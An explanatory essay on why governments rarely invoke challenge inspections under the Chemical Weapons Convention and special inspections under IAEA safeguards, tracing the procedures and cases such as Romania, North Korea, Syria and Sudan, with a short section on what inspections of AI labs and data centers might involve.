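# Why states rarely use challenge inspections, and what that means for AI audits

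## What is a challenge inspection, and how would one run?

Arms control treaties commit states to give up or limit certain weapons. A state can sign a treaty and break it in secret, so many of these treaties also set out how the parties will check on one another, which diplomats call verification. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that verification has two functions. It deters cheating, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to try, and it assures the parties that the others are complying.

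A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, that one party to a treaty requests because it suspects another of a violation. Some treaties allow them because a government that meant to cheat would presumably do so at a site it had not declared, and routine inspections cover declared sites. In a routine inspection, international inspectors visit under a schedule or a quota and compare what they find with the state's declaration. These visits do not imply suspicion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) describes its own as cooperative events, in which inspectors confirm declarations and do not investigate. States also monitor each other with satellites, listening posts and other intelligence tools, which treaty lawyers call national technical means. These tools need no permission from the state being watched, but satellites cannot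 see inside buildings.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the most elaborate procedure for challenge inspections. The treaty has been in force since 1997, has 193 parties, and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors, and its Executive Council consists of 41 member states. Governments have hardly used their right to a challenge inspection, even while publicly accusing one another of breaking the treaty. This is relevant to artificial intelligence because proposals for international agreements on AI now include rights to inspect the companies that develop it and the buildings where it runs.

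### The request and the vote

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every party the right to request an inspection of any facility or location on another party's territory, or anywhere else under that party's jurisdiction or control. The inspected state has no right to refuse. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

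Because there was no real challenge inspection to study, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington in May 2002 and worked through an invented one. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes it with clock times. In the scenario, the United States suspects a country called Erehwon of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain complex, a site of about 700 acres and 50 buildings. The American evidence consists of a report from a doctor who met a worker from the plant, an intercepted telephone call between two managers, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. The Director-General receives the American request for an inspection at 7:45 a.m. on Monday, July 1.

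The requesting state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an international airport), the size and type of the site, and the proposed observer. It must also say which provisions the requesting state believes the other state may have broken, and give the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can leave out the exact location at first, as long as it supplies it in time for the Director-General to pass it on 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land. The Washington experts advised holding the location back to keep some surprise.

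Parties disagree about whether the accuser must ask for an explanation first. Under Article IX they "should, whenever possible" try to settle their doubts by consultation, and a state that receives a question has ten days to answer it. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, China, Iran and Russia have read this as a duty to exhaust consultation before any challenge. The European Union has replied that the negotiators replaced an earlier "shall" with "should". The EU's reading is stronger, since the same sentence begins by preserving the right to request an inspection. The political question is harder, because the experts in Tucker expected many countries to take an unannounced request as an insult but also saw that a polite inquiry would give a violator time to clean up.

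Once the Executive Council has the request, it has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and only by a three-quarter majority of all its members. The Council has 41 members, so 31 must vote to stop the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, but the threshold stays at 31, so a member that abstains or fails to appear has the same effect as one that votes for the inspection. If both states sat on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote to stop the inspection, and nine abstentions or absences would be enough for it to go ahead.

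This is a blocking vote, so the inspection proceeds unless enough members vote to stop it. Under an approving vote, it would proceed only if enough members agreed, and every absence would count against it. The 12-hour deadline makes blocking even harder. Tucker notes that many Council representatives worked from Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from their capitals, in time. The Secretariat keeps preparing during the Council's deliberations, which may not delay the inspection. In the invented case, the Council meets at 1:00 p.m. and lacks the votes to stop the inspection, so preparations continue.

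### From the airport to the gate

The Director-General must send the inspected state the request, including the site's location, at least 12 hours before the inspectors' planned arrival. Erehwon gets its notice at 4:00 a.m. on Tuesday for a flight due at 4:20 p.m. The four-person advance team lands late, and Erehwon's officials formally record its arrival as 5:00 p.m., the time from which the next deadlines are counted.

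The two sides then settle the site's perimeter. The requesting state has already proposed one, which must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the inspected state accepts it, the team must be at the perimeter within 36 hours of landing. If not, the inspected state has 24 hours to propose an alternative, which must enclose the whole of the requested perimeter. Greengarden supposes that Syria would have offered a much narrower perimeter in an imagined 2018 inspection of a Syrian research centre, but Part X rules that out. A wider perimeter can also help a state with something to hide. As the Washington experts pointed out, it keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, and it adds ground over which to scatter the evidence.

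If the two sides cannot agree on a perimeter, the inspected state must still bring the team to the alternative perimeter by the 36-hour mark. Talks may continue there for up to 72 hours, after which the alternative perimeter becomes final. The inspected state must let the team inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours, the sum of these two periods. Including the 12 hours of notice, it has about 120 hours, or five days, between warning and entry. Declared sites get less time. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and for most kinds of declared facility, the briefing and discussion before access may last no more than three hours.

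Erehwon uses almost all of this time. Its officials refuse to leave the airport until the other 26 inspectors have landed and every piece of equipment has passed examination. They agree to a perimeter at 9:00 p.m. on Wednesday, and after a five-hour bus ride the team arrives there at 2:00 a.m. on Thursday, 33 hours after the advance party landed. Although the perimeter is no longer in dispute, the officials keep the inspectors outside until 5:00 a.m. on Sunday, exactly 108 hours after the advance party landed. This delay is hard to reconcile with the text of Part X, which requires access "as soon as possible" and within 108 hours at the latest. However, Tucker records that the US Department of Defense also considered the full 108 hours an absolute right, and that others disputed this.

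During the wait, the inspected state must record the vehicles that leave the site, starting within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. According to the workshop record, the OPCW placed no trust in this measure. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They may film the gates, examine departing vehicles, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not search people who leave, or their private cars.

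### Inside the fence

Once inside, the team has 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more. The clock runs through the night, so the Washington experts expected inspectors to rotate through eight hours of inspection, eight of reports and support, and eight of rest. They would interview managers, go through production records and purchase orders, and take a few samples. The treaty requires them to start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and to collect only facts relevant to the suspicion.

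The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see in each room. These limits, called "managed access" in the treaty, are meant to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or restrict sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products are present. It may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

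Along with these rights, the inspected state has duties. It must allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, for example, officials would need a criminal warrant if a private owner refused entry. If the state holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway. It may not use national security to conceal a violation.

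Erehwon shows how far a state can stretch the arrangement. Its officials offer the inspectors five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen by number, and all five are empty. When the team leader asks to see what looks like a high-security area down a corridor, the officials reply that the random draw did not include it. Several of the experts thought this misused the technique, which suits a row of identical bunkers far better than a laboratory whose rooms serve different purposes. They would have had the team walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing which rooms to inspect.

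Negotiators accepted managed access because a right to inspect "any time, any place" made some protection for secrets necessary. The right covers intelligence offices, nuclear weapons plants and the pilot plants of chemical companies, nearly all of which have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and a government that granted it was also granting it to its rivals. Exempting sensitive sites would have shown a violator where it could work without being inspected. Managed access instead keeps every site open to inspection and protects particular documents or machines within it. Asada's chapter in Thakur and Haru treats managed access and the five-day timeline as the outcome of a long negotiation between demands for access and for secrecy, which no treaty could satisfy in full.

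British experience suggests that the compromise can work, at least for the host. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the Washington workshop that officials had learned from practice inspections at British government sites that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the staff prepare carefully. Hosts can legitimately use some of the 108 hours for that preparation. The workshop concluded, however, that managed access offers inspectors few if any benefits, and that they grow suspicious when a host asks for much of it.

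The inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing state or the inspected state. The accusing state can follow events only through its observer, who may come from its own government or from a third country that belongs to the treaty. The inspected state should as a rule accept the observer. It can refuse, but the final report will record the refusal. The observer may stay in contact with the accusing state's embassy, is told of the team's findings throughout, and may make recommendations, which the team is free to ignore. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees. In one British practice inspection, the person playing the observer had instructions to collect intelligence. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room, and the observer then called a press conference and accused them of a cover-up.

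### The report and the Council's review

The inspectors have 72 hours after returning to their base to produce a preliminary report. A draft of the final report goes to the inspected state within 20 days of the end of the inspection, so that the state can point out confidential material, and the final version is due within 30 days. The final report contains facts and the team's assessment of how much access and cooperation it received, so that any obstruction is at least recorded. It goes to every party to the treaty.

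Under Article IX, the Executive Council judges whether a violation has occurred, whether the request fell within the scope of the treaty, and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether that state should bear some of the inspection's cost. In the workshop's story, the inspectors leave Chamberlain with a few negative samples and some unresolved ambiguities, and Erehwon's deputy foreign minister demands that Washington pay for expenses, lost profits and punitive damages. The treaty covers only the financial implications of the inspection itself, but the public embarrassment would still be real.

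### Special inspections under nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspections work differently. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning checks that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these checks under an agreement with each state, modeled on the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*. Routine inspections cover only certain "strategic points", the places through which nuclear material should flow. The agreements also allow the IAEA to carry out a special inspection if it considers that the information a state has made available, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for the IAEA to do its job.

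Here the Agency itself starts the process. If its inspectors find that a state's declaration does not match their measurements, the state can explain the discrepancy. If the explanation fails, the Director General can ask for further access, and if the state refuses, the question goes to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) recounts how this happened with North Korea. The Agency found inconsistencies in the country's first declaration in 1992, received no satisfactory answers, and requested a special inspection. When North Korea did not comply, the Board determined that access was "essential and urgent", which turned the request into an obligation. North Korea still refused, and the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can also cut off its assistance to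 a state that fails to correct a breach, call for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend the state's rights as a member. But it has neither the authority nor the means to physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material.

Under the CWC, a government must itself accuse another government of a possible breach, whereas under nuclear safeguards the IAEA reports that its information is insufficient and asks for more. The request need not be hostile. In 1992, Romania invited a special inspection of experiments that its former regime had concealed. Finding a secret nuclear site usually takes intelligence capabilities that, as UNIDIR observes, the IAEA lacks, but a government can pass on what it knows without lodging the complaint itself. The drawback is that if the suspected state resists, the IAEA needs its Board to vote for action, whereas a CWC challenge inspection goes ahead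 unless 31 states vote to stop it.

### AI labs and data centers

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies, or parts of companies, that develop AI models. A data center is a building, or a group of them, that houses computers and their power supply and cooling. The largest AI models run on many thousands of specialised chips in data centers, which provide compute, the computing power for training or running a model. An AI audit is an examination of a developer's models, records, staff or computing facilities by someone outside the company. At a lab, an auditor might ask for the records of a training run, the results of safety tests, access to the model itself, including unreleased versions, and conversations with the engineers. At a data center, an inspector might count the chips and check their serial numbers, compare the electricity bill with the declared activity,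 and read the logs that show which jobs ran, for whom and for how long. A lab and the data center it uses may be in different countries and have different owners, since many labs rent their compute. An inspector who wanted to know whether a company had trained a forbidden model might therefore need one government's consent to question its engineers and another's to see the machines.

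## How often have these rights been used, and what have states done instead?

There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention from April 1997, when the treaty took effect, to the start of December 2026. The OPCW has carried out many other non-routine operations, none of which were challenge inspections. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), Fernando Arias, its head at the time, named Syria, Ukraine, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom as places where it had done so over the previous ten years.

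The IAEA has invoked its special inspection power in two known cases, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused, so only Romania has received a special inspection.

The Ottawa Convention, a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, contains a comparable right. A party that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the answer does not satisfy it, a meeting of the parties can decide by majority to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, who may stay in the country for 14 days. The parties seem never to have sent one. In 2025, after several Thai soldiers stepped on mines along the border with Cambodia, Thailand accused Cambodia of having newly laid them and complained to the treaty's other members and the Secretary-General, but no mission is known to have followed.

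| Right | Known uses to December 2026 | Inspections carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | None | None |
| Special inspection, IAEA safeguards | Romania, 1992 (by invitation); North Korea, 1993 (refused) | One, in Romania |
| Fact-finding mission, Ottawa Convention | None | None |
| Complaint to the UN Security Council, Biological Weapons Convention | Russia, 2022 (voted down) | None |

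### Romania asks for its own inspection

Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist government ruled Romania until the revolution of December 1989. Romania had joined the NPT in 1970 and so owed the IAEA a full account of its nuclear material. In 1992 the new government told the Agency that the old account was incomplete and invited it to carry out a special inspection. The inspectors found that staff at the nuclear research institute in Pitești had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. This was far too little for a bomb, which the IAEA estimates would take roughly eight kilograms, or 80,000 times as much. But separating plutonium is one of the main routes to a bomb, and Romania had a duty to declare the work whatever the quantity. The IAEA's Board of Governors passed the finding to the UN Security Council for information, and no penalty followed.

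Romania's inspection involved almost none of the difficulties of a challenge inspection. The new government was reporting on a regime that Romanians had overthrown, so an embarrassing finding discredited that regime and helped the government show that it had broken with the past. No foreign state had to reveal intelligence or risk being wrong in public. Syria's new authorities have been in a similar position since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and they have let OPCW teams into sites that his government never declared. Romania is therefore weak evidence that a special inspection works against a state that does not want one.

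### Two accusations, one complaint

Cuba made an accusation against the United States over its naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but no state requested an inspection. The wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have allowed one, because the United States controls the base even though it is on Cuban soil.

Russia went further in 2022, under a different treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors of its own. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may submit a complaint, with all the evidence it can supply, to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation. Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both accused governments said that the laboratories did public health work and that the American money was meant to keep dangerous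 pathogens secure. At Russia's request, the treaty's parties held a formal consultative meeting in Geneva in September, but they reached no agreement about the charge. In October Russia lodged the first Article VI complaint in the treaty's history, with a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of the Council's 15 members to investigate.

The Council voted on November 2, 2022. Russia and China supported the draft, the United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto. Western governments dismissed the complaint as propaganda for the invasion of Ukraine, and the American ambassador said it rested on disinformation and bad faith.

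A government can use a right to accuse for purposes other than finding out the truth, and the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention let the Executive Council stop frivolous or abusive requests with such cases in mind. But blocking an inspection takes a three-quarter majority, and that rule would not have stopped Russia's proposal. On a body of 15 members, a three-quarter majority would be 12 votes, and Russia's opponents had three. The ten abstentions that defeated the proposal in New York would have let it through under the Convention's rule, which helps an accuser whether or not the accusation is honest.

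### What governments ask for instead

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers several less confrontational procedures than challenge inspections, and governments that suspect a violation have preferred them. The mildest is bilateral consultation, in which one government raises its doubts directly with another. Governments rarely publish these exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell how many there have been or how they ended.

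A party that wants the matter on record can send a clarification request through the Executive Council, under paragraph 4 of Article IX. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, through the Director-General, to the state concerned, which writes its own answer. If the requesting party finds the answer inadequate, it can ask the Council to obtain more. The Council may then have the Director-General assemble a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. A party whose doubts persist can ask for a special session of the Council, and after 60 days for a special session of all the parties. The process doesn't involve entering a site, and the requesting party doesn't have to allege a violation outright.

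A technical assistance visit sends OPCW staff to a state that has invited them. Ukraine has used this procedure three times since Russia's full-scale invasion. Its third request concerned an incident on February 28, 2025, at a border guard observation post near the village of Mariivka, close to the front line. The OPCW's team made two trips. It gathered documents and witness testimony, and it received seven samples that Ukrainian investigators had already collected: two grenade shells, two soil samples, two vegetation samples, and the remains of a drone. The team checked that the samples had stayed in proper custody. Two laboratories, working separately, then found CS, a tear gas that police use but the convention prohibits as a method of warfare. Ukraine received the report on June 20 and had it sent to every party to the convention.

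The visits established that CS was present on the battlefield, but not who had used it. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026), the Secretariat has a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and member states decide case by case whether to extend it to another country. On July 7, 2025, Ukraine had asked for an investigation to identify perpetrators, and the Secretariat replied that Ukraine should raise the idea with the other parties.

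On the same day, Russia also asked for a technical assistance visit, so that the OPCW could receive samples Russia said it had collected on Ukrainian territory. Eight months later, the two sides were still discussing the legal and technical details. Each country was asking inspectors to examine evidence it held itself. Neither is known to have asked for an inspection of the other's sites, although Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches of the convention by the time of the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

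Some governments investigate on their own and send the OPCW the result. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom told the Director-General that, by their own analysis, the toxin epibatidine had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024. The Director-General replied that any such use of a toxin counts as use of a chemical weapon, and sent all parties the letters and Russia's notes on the subject. The OPCW statement about this exchange does not mention any request for an inspection.

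### Sudan: from sanctions to clarification requests

Sudan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1999. Since April 2023 its army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The broadcaster France 24 reported that in September 2024 aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base and, eight days later, on the al-Jaili oil refinery north of Khartoum, which the RSF held at the time. Chlorine is an industrial chemical used to treat drinking water. A state may possess it freely, but may not use it as a weapon or build munitions to spread it. Sudan's government denies having done either.

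The United States acted first, and outside the OPCW. On January 16, 2025, it imposed sanctions on the commander of Sudan's army, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, alleging chemical weapons use but publishing no evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. On April 24 the State Department determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. Restrictions on US exports and on access to US government credit followed in June.

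Sudan protested that the United States should have gone through the OPCW. The complaint is fair politically, but Article IX does not require a party to request an inspection before imposing its own sanctions. Acting alone also had practical advantages for the United States, because a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons lets the government penalise a country on its own determination, without showing inspectors the evidence or risking an unfavourable vote in The Hague.

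Three other African states, Benin, Chad and Mauritania, brought the matter to the Executive Council in June 2025. Each sent a clarification request, with the support of Guinea-Bissau. In its *Note Verbale* (2025), dated June 4, the Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW asked the Council to consider "reports and assessments issued by third States Parties" about the use of chemical weapons in Sudan. Mauritania did not present any findings of its own. The United States, which had made the best-known finding, is not on the Director-General's list of requesters.

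By June 23 Sudan had answered all three. The correspondence went to the parties over the OPCW's internal platform, so the public cannot judge how full the answers were. In July the Director-General reported that the Secretariat had still received no "sufficiently substantiated elements" regarding the allegations. According to the Sudan Tribune, Sudan's delegation told the Council that nobody could handle the allegations objectively without seeing the information behind them, and that the United States had said it was willing to provide data through technical talks between the two countries. The British government welcomed those talks at the Council's next session.

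They did not settle anything. By March 2026 the Director-General was describing a dialogue "under the direct purview of the Council" and no adequately supported request for further work:

"I reiterate that the Secretariat has no authority to act on its own initiative."

The Director-General's remark about substantiation confirms that, as of March, no government had put a serious case before the Secretariat. It is not a finding that a challenge inspection would have failed for lack of proof. Article IX sets no test of proof, and the Director-General checks only that a request contains the required particulars.

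### Sudan: the stockpile reports and the offer of help

The dispute escalated in July 2026. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) describes a Council session at which the United States repeated its charge and Sudan circulated an interim report from a national committee set up by al-Burhan's government. The committee wrote that it had inspected sites, conducted interviews and found nothing to support the allegations at the locations it examined. The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, answered that a domestic body could not replace independent verification, and called on Sudan to give the Secretariat "unhindered, transparent access". On July 20, new American sanctions barred airlines owned by Sudan's government from flying to or from the United States.

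Sudan then said that it had offered to receive American experts and that Washington had ignored the offer (Sudan Tribune, 2026). The government also said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). So by the end of July, both governments were publicly in favor of OPCW access. Washington could have tested Sudan's sincerity by requesting a challenge inspection under Article IX, which would not have needed Sudan's consent. Instead, it demanded that Sudan's government grant access.

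On September 5, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* published separate investigations of a dossier on Sudan's alleged chemical weapons. Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026) reports that the dossier came from security officials of an unnamed Middle Eastern country. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) summarises the Post's findings: a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, shipments of chlorine originally meant for civilian use, and two sites linked to making and testing the weapons. The Post consulted more than two dozen intelligence officials, weapons inspectors and human rights experts, who found the material credible but said that confirming a programme would require visiting the sites, questioning witnesses and examining physical evidence.

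The source of the dossier calls for some caution, because foreign governments have taken sides in Sudan's war and the country that supplied the files remained anonymous. But unlike rumours of gas attacks, the reports identified particular places for an inspection team to visit. According to the New York Times's account, relayed in The National's *Bomb tests and dead scorpions* (2026), two foreign officials and a former American official said that US officials had used some of the images in January 2025 to assess whether Sudan had chemical weapons. The United States had therefore held part of the dossier for about 20 months, and had used it for sanctions.

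A team of former OPCW officials reached a more cautious conclusion that same month. They had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi, including survivors of the incidents and a health worker who had treated casualties. Two witnesses, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft and barrel-like objects over the al-Jaili refinery, and said that around 20 workers then developed acute breathing problems. In its report, the team called the evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals credible and consistent, but did not conclude that chemical weapons were the cause. The team suggested that the refinery clinic's medical records, if they survive, could provide more information. Two of the former officials called on the OPCW and its members to investigate.

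In October 2025, Human Rights Watch urged all parties to the convention to support an OPCW investigation, including by a challenge inspection, and asked the United States to publish its evidence (*Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*, 2025). Other groups have made less specific appeals. Somoud, a Sudanese civilian alliance, demanded an OPCW probe in November 2025 (Sudan Tribune, *Sudan civilian bloc demands OPCW probe into army chemical weapons use*, 2025), and African organisations made a similar call in October 2026 (The National, *African NGO forum urges Sudan to open sites to chemical weapons inspectors*, 2026). No government is known to have publicly proposed a challenge inspection, even after the September reports.

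The OPCW could do little more than remind governments that a member state had to make the request. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) quotes the organisation as "ready to offer further support, should it be formally requested". Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told the newspaper that the mandate could come only from the member states. The article also cites unnamed sources who said Washington might press Sudan to investigate itself, admit to a programme and destroy the weapons, which would give the White House a success to announce.

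At the annual conference of the convention's parties, which opened in The Hague on November 23, 2026, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, tried a gentler approach. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that Dallafior told delegates about a meeting with Sudan's representative and an offer of technical assistance for Sudan's national investigation. Dallafior also asked any state with relevant information to share it with the Secretariat. Sudan told the conference that its national committee had begun to verify the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), which relays an account from Sudan's state news agency. The agency's account of Sudan's statement does not mention the offer.

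The conference also approved a list of African members for the Executive Council under which Sudan loses its seat in May 2027. allAfrica presents this as a diplomatic setback, but Rwanda loses its seat at the same time, so it may be ordinary rotation. Until then, Sudan sits on the council that is considering its case, although it could not vote on a challenge inspection of its own territory.

Technical assistance suited Ukraine because the government that invited the inspectors wanted them to find evidence. In Sudan, the government that would host them is itself under suspicion. If al-Burhan's government accepts the offer, OPCW experts would support an inquiry that it controls and whose interim report has already found no evidence against it. They might still gain access to places that outsiders have not seen, and a refusal would be awkward for a government that says it welcomes verification.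 But Sudan would decide what to ask them to examine, whereas a challenge inspection would let the requesting state name the sites.

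## Do states hold back because they fear escalation?

One explanation for why no state has requested a challenge inspection is that governments fear what would follow. A request publicly accuses another state, which may then refuse or retaliate. If the United States had requested a challenge inspection of Sudan in July 2026 and Sudan had turned the inspectors away, the United States would have had to punish Sudan or let every other government see that it could refuse without being punished. Sudan could also have retaliated by requesting an inspection of an American site or by giving the 90 days' notice required to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention. This explanation works only if the accused state is likely to refuse or retaliate, and if the accuser would find that worse than living with its suspicion.

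Decades before diplomats negotiated the right to a challenge inspection, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection – What?* (1961) that a government tempted to cheat will consider what other governments would do if they found out. If it expects them to do nothing, the prospect of detection will not restrain it. Iklé also expected democracies to hesitate, since a firm response is expensive or dangerous and politicians can usually find some doubt in the evidence.

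A government can keep its suspicion private until it requests an inspection. If the accused state refuses, everyone knows that it has broken at least its duty to admit inspectors, and everyone can watch how the accuser responds. A government with no response ready therefore has a reason not to ask, even if it is sure of a violation.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state could easily retaliate in kind, because it has the same right to request an inspection and the Executive Council could hardly block it. It could name an American pharmaceutical plant or a British army laboratory, for example. Managed access would protect most of the site's secrets, but the host would still have to prepare the site and receive the team, probably with reporters outside. No government is known to have faced such a counter-request. The closest example is the two Koreas' attempt to agree on mutual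 nuclear inspections in 1992. South Korea wanted short-notice inspections of suspected sites in the North, North Korea wanted access to American bases in the South, and the talks broke down.

The IAEA itself requests special inspections, so the accused state cannot retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser. It can still escalate by shutting out inspectors, expanding its nuclear programme or leaving the NPT.

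### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, the nuclear complex where it did this work. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several operations in different years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same fuel. North Korea had apparently made more plutonium than it admitted, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the IAEA believed there might be enough for one or two weapons.

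The missing waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Two undeclared sites at Yongbyon looked like places to store it, but North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear function. On February 9, 1993, Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and Blix took the case to the Board of Governors, where members saw American satellite photographs of the sites in a closed session. This was delicate because many Board members have long been sensitive about the Agency's use of outside intelligence (Simpson 2008, *IAEA special inspections after Israel's raid on Syria*).

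On February 25 the Board demanded access. Fifteen days later, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. The Board reported the case to the UN Security Council in April. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

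The inspectors still could not enter the two sites. In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting the IAEA carry out its standard checks. Measuring that fuel would have helped show whether North Korea had removed an earlier load and extracted plutonium from it. In June, according to UNIDIR, the Board concluded that North Korea was widening its non-compliance. The United States began gathering support for sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, and the Pentagon studied an attack on Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with an offer to negotiate.

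The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and the related plants under IAEA monitoring and stayed in the NPT. In return, the United States agreed to arrange new power reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. North Korea did not have to return to full compliance until a significant portion of the project was complete, so it could put off for years the questions that had prompted the special inspection request. The project was never finished, and the IAEA never got its answers. North Korea told the inspectors to leave at the end of 2002, after Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

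This was a discouraging precedent for officials in Vienna, since a state had refused a special inspection, threatened to leave the NPT and been promised reactors. But the inspection request caused only part of the crisis. The threat to leave followed directly from it, but the danger of war peaked 16 months after the request, over the reactor fuel. North Korea would have had its reactor and its undeclared plutonium even if Blix had never asked to see the two sites. The freeze also kept the reactor shut for eight years, which the IAEA could not have achieved by staying silent.

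### Syria after the 2007 bombing

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. American intelligence officials later said it was an unfinished reactor of North Korean design, meant to produce plutonium. Syria had declared no such reactor and denied that one existed.

Five months after the raid, Simpson predicted that the IAEA would probably not request a special inspection without concrete evidence. Syria could have contested the request before the Board, whose members tended to be cautious and had agreed in 1992 that special inspections should be rare. Simpson thought a failed request would hurt the Agency's credibility more than making no request. The escalation the IAEA had to fear over Syria also included a fight among its own members, who fund it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Agency's members voted to suspend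 technical assistance to Israel. A dispute over Israel's credentials the next year led the United States to walk out, suspend its membership for five months and freeze its funding. Blix reportedly warned that a longer absence could cripple the Agency.

Syria let inspectors visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium of a type that Syria had not declared. Syria then refused further access to the site and to three others that the IAEA had linked to it. In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009) called this a textbook case for a special inspection. Goldschmidt had previously run the IAEA's safeguards department. The paper attributed the IAEA's reluctance to the North Korean crisis, and warned that the right to special inspections might become unusable if the IAEA passed it over again.

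They also proposed a way to limit the escalation. If Syria refused, the Board could find it in non-compliance but delay the report to the Security Council, or send it for information only, as it had with Romania. Council members could promise Syria no sanctions if it cooperated, even if the building proved to have been a reactor. Syria would then have had less to lose by admitting inspectors. The plan depended on Syria believing the promise and on Council members keeping it once they had proof of a reactor.

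Pressure for a special inspection in Syria grew in 2010. Gregory Schulte, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, recommended diplomacy backed by the prospect of one. In November Herman Nackaerts, the head of the IAEA's inspection department, said that the threshold for special inspections had become very high and that the IAEA wanted to "lower the threshold". He wanted to be able to use them without first having a major case of non-compliance. According to *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'* (2010), a Reuters report in the Mail & Guardian, diplomats and analysts still expected the IAEA to avoid escalating the dispute while tension with Iran was rising.

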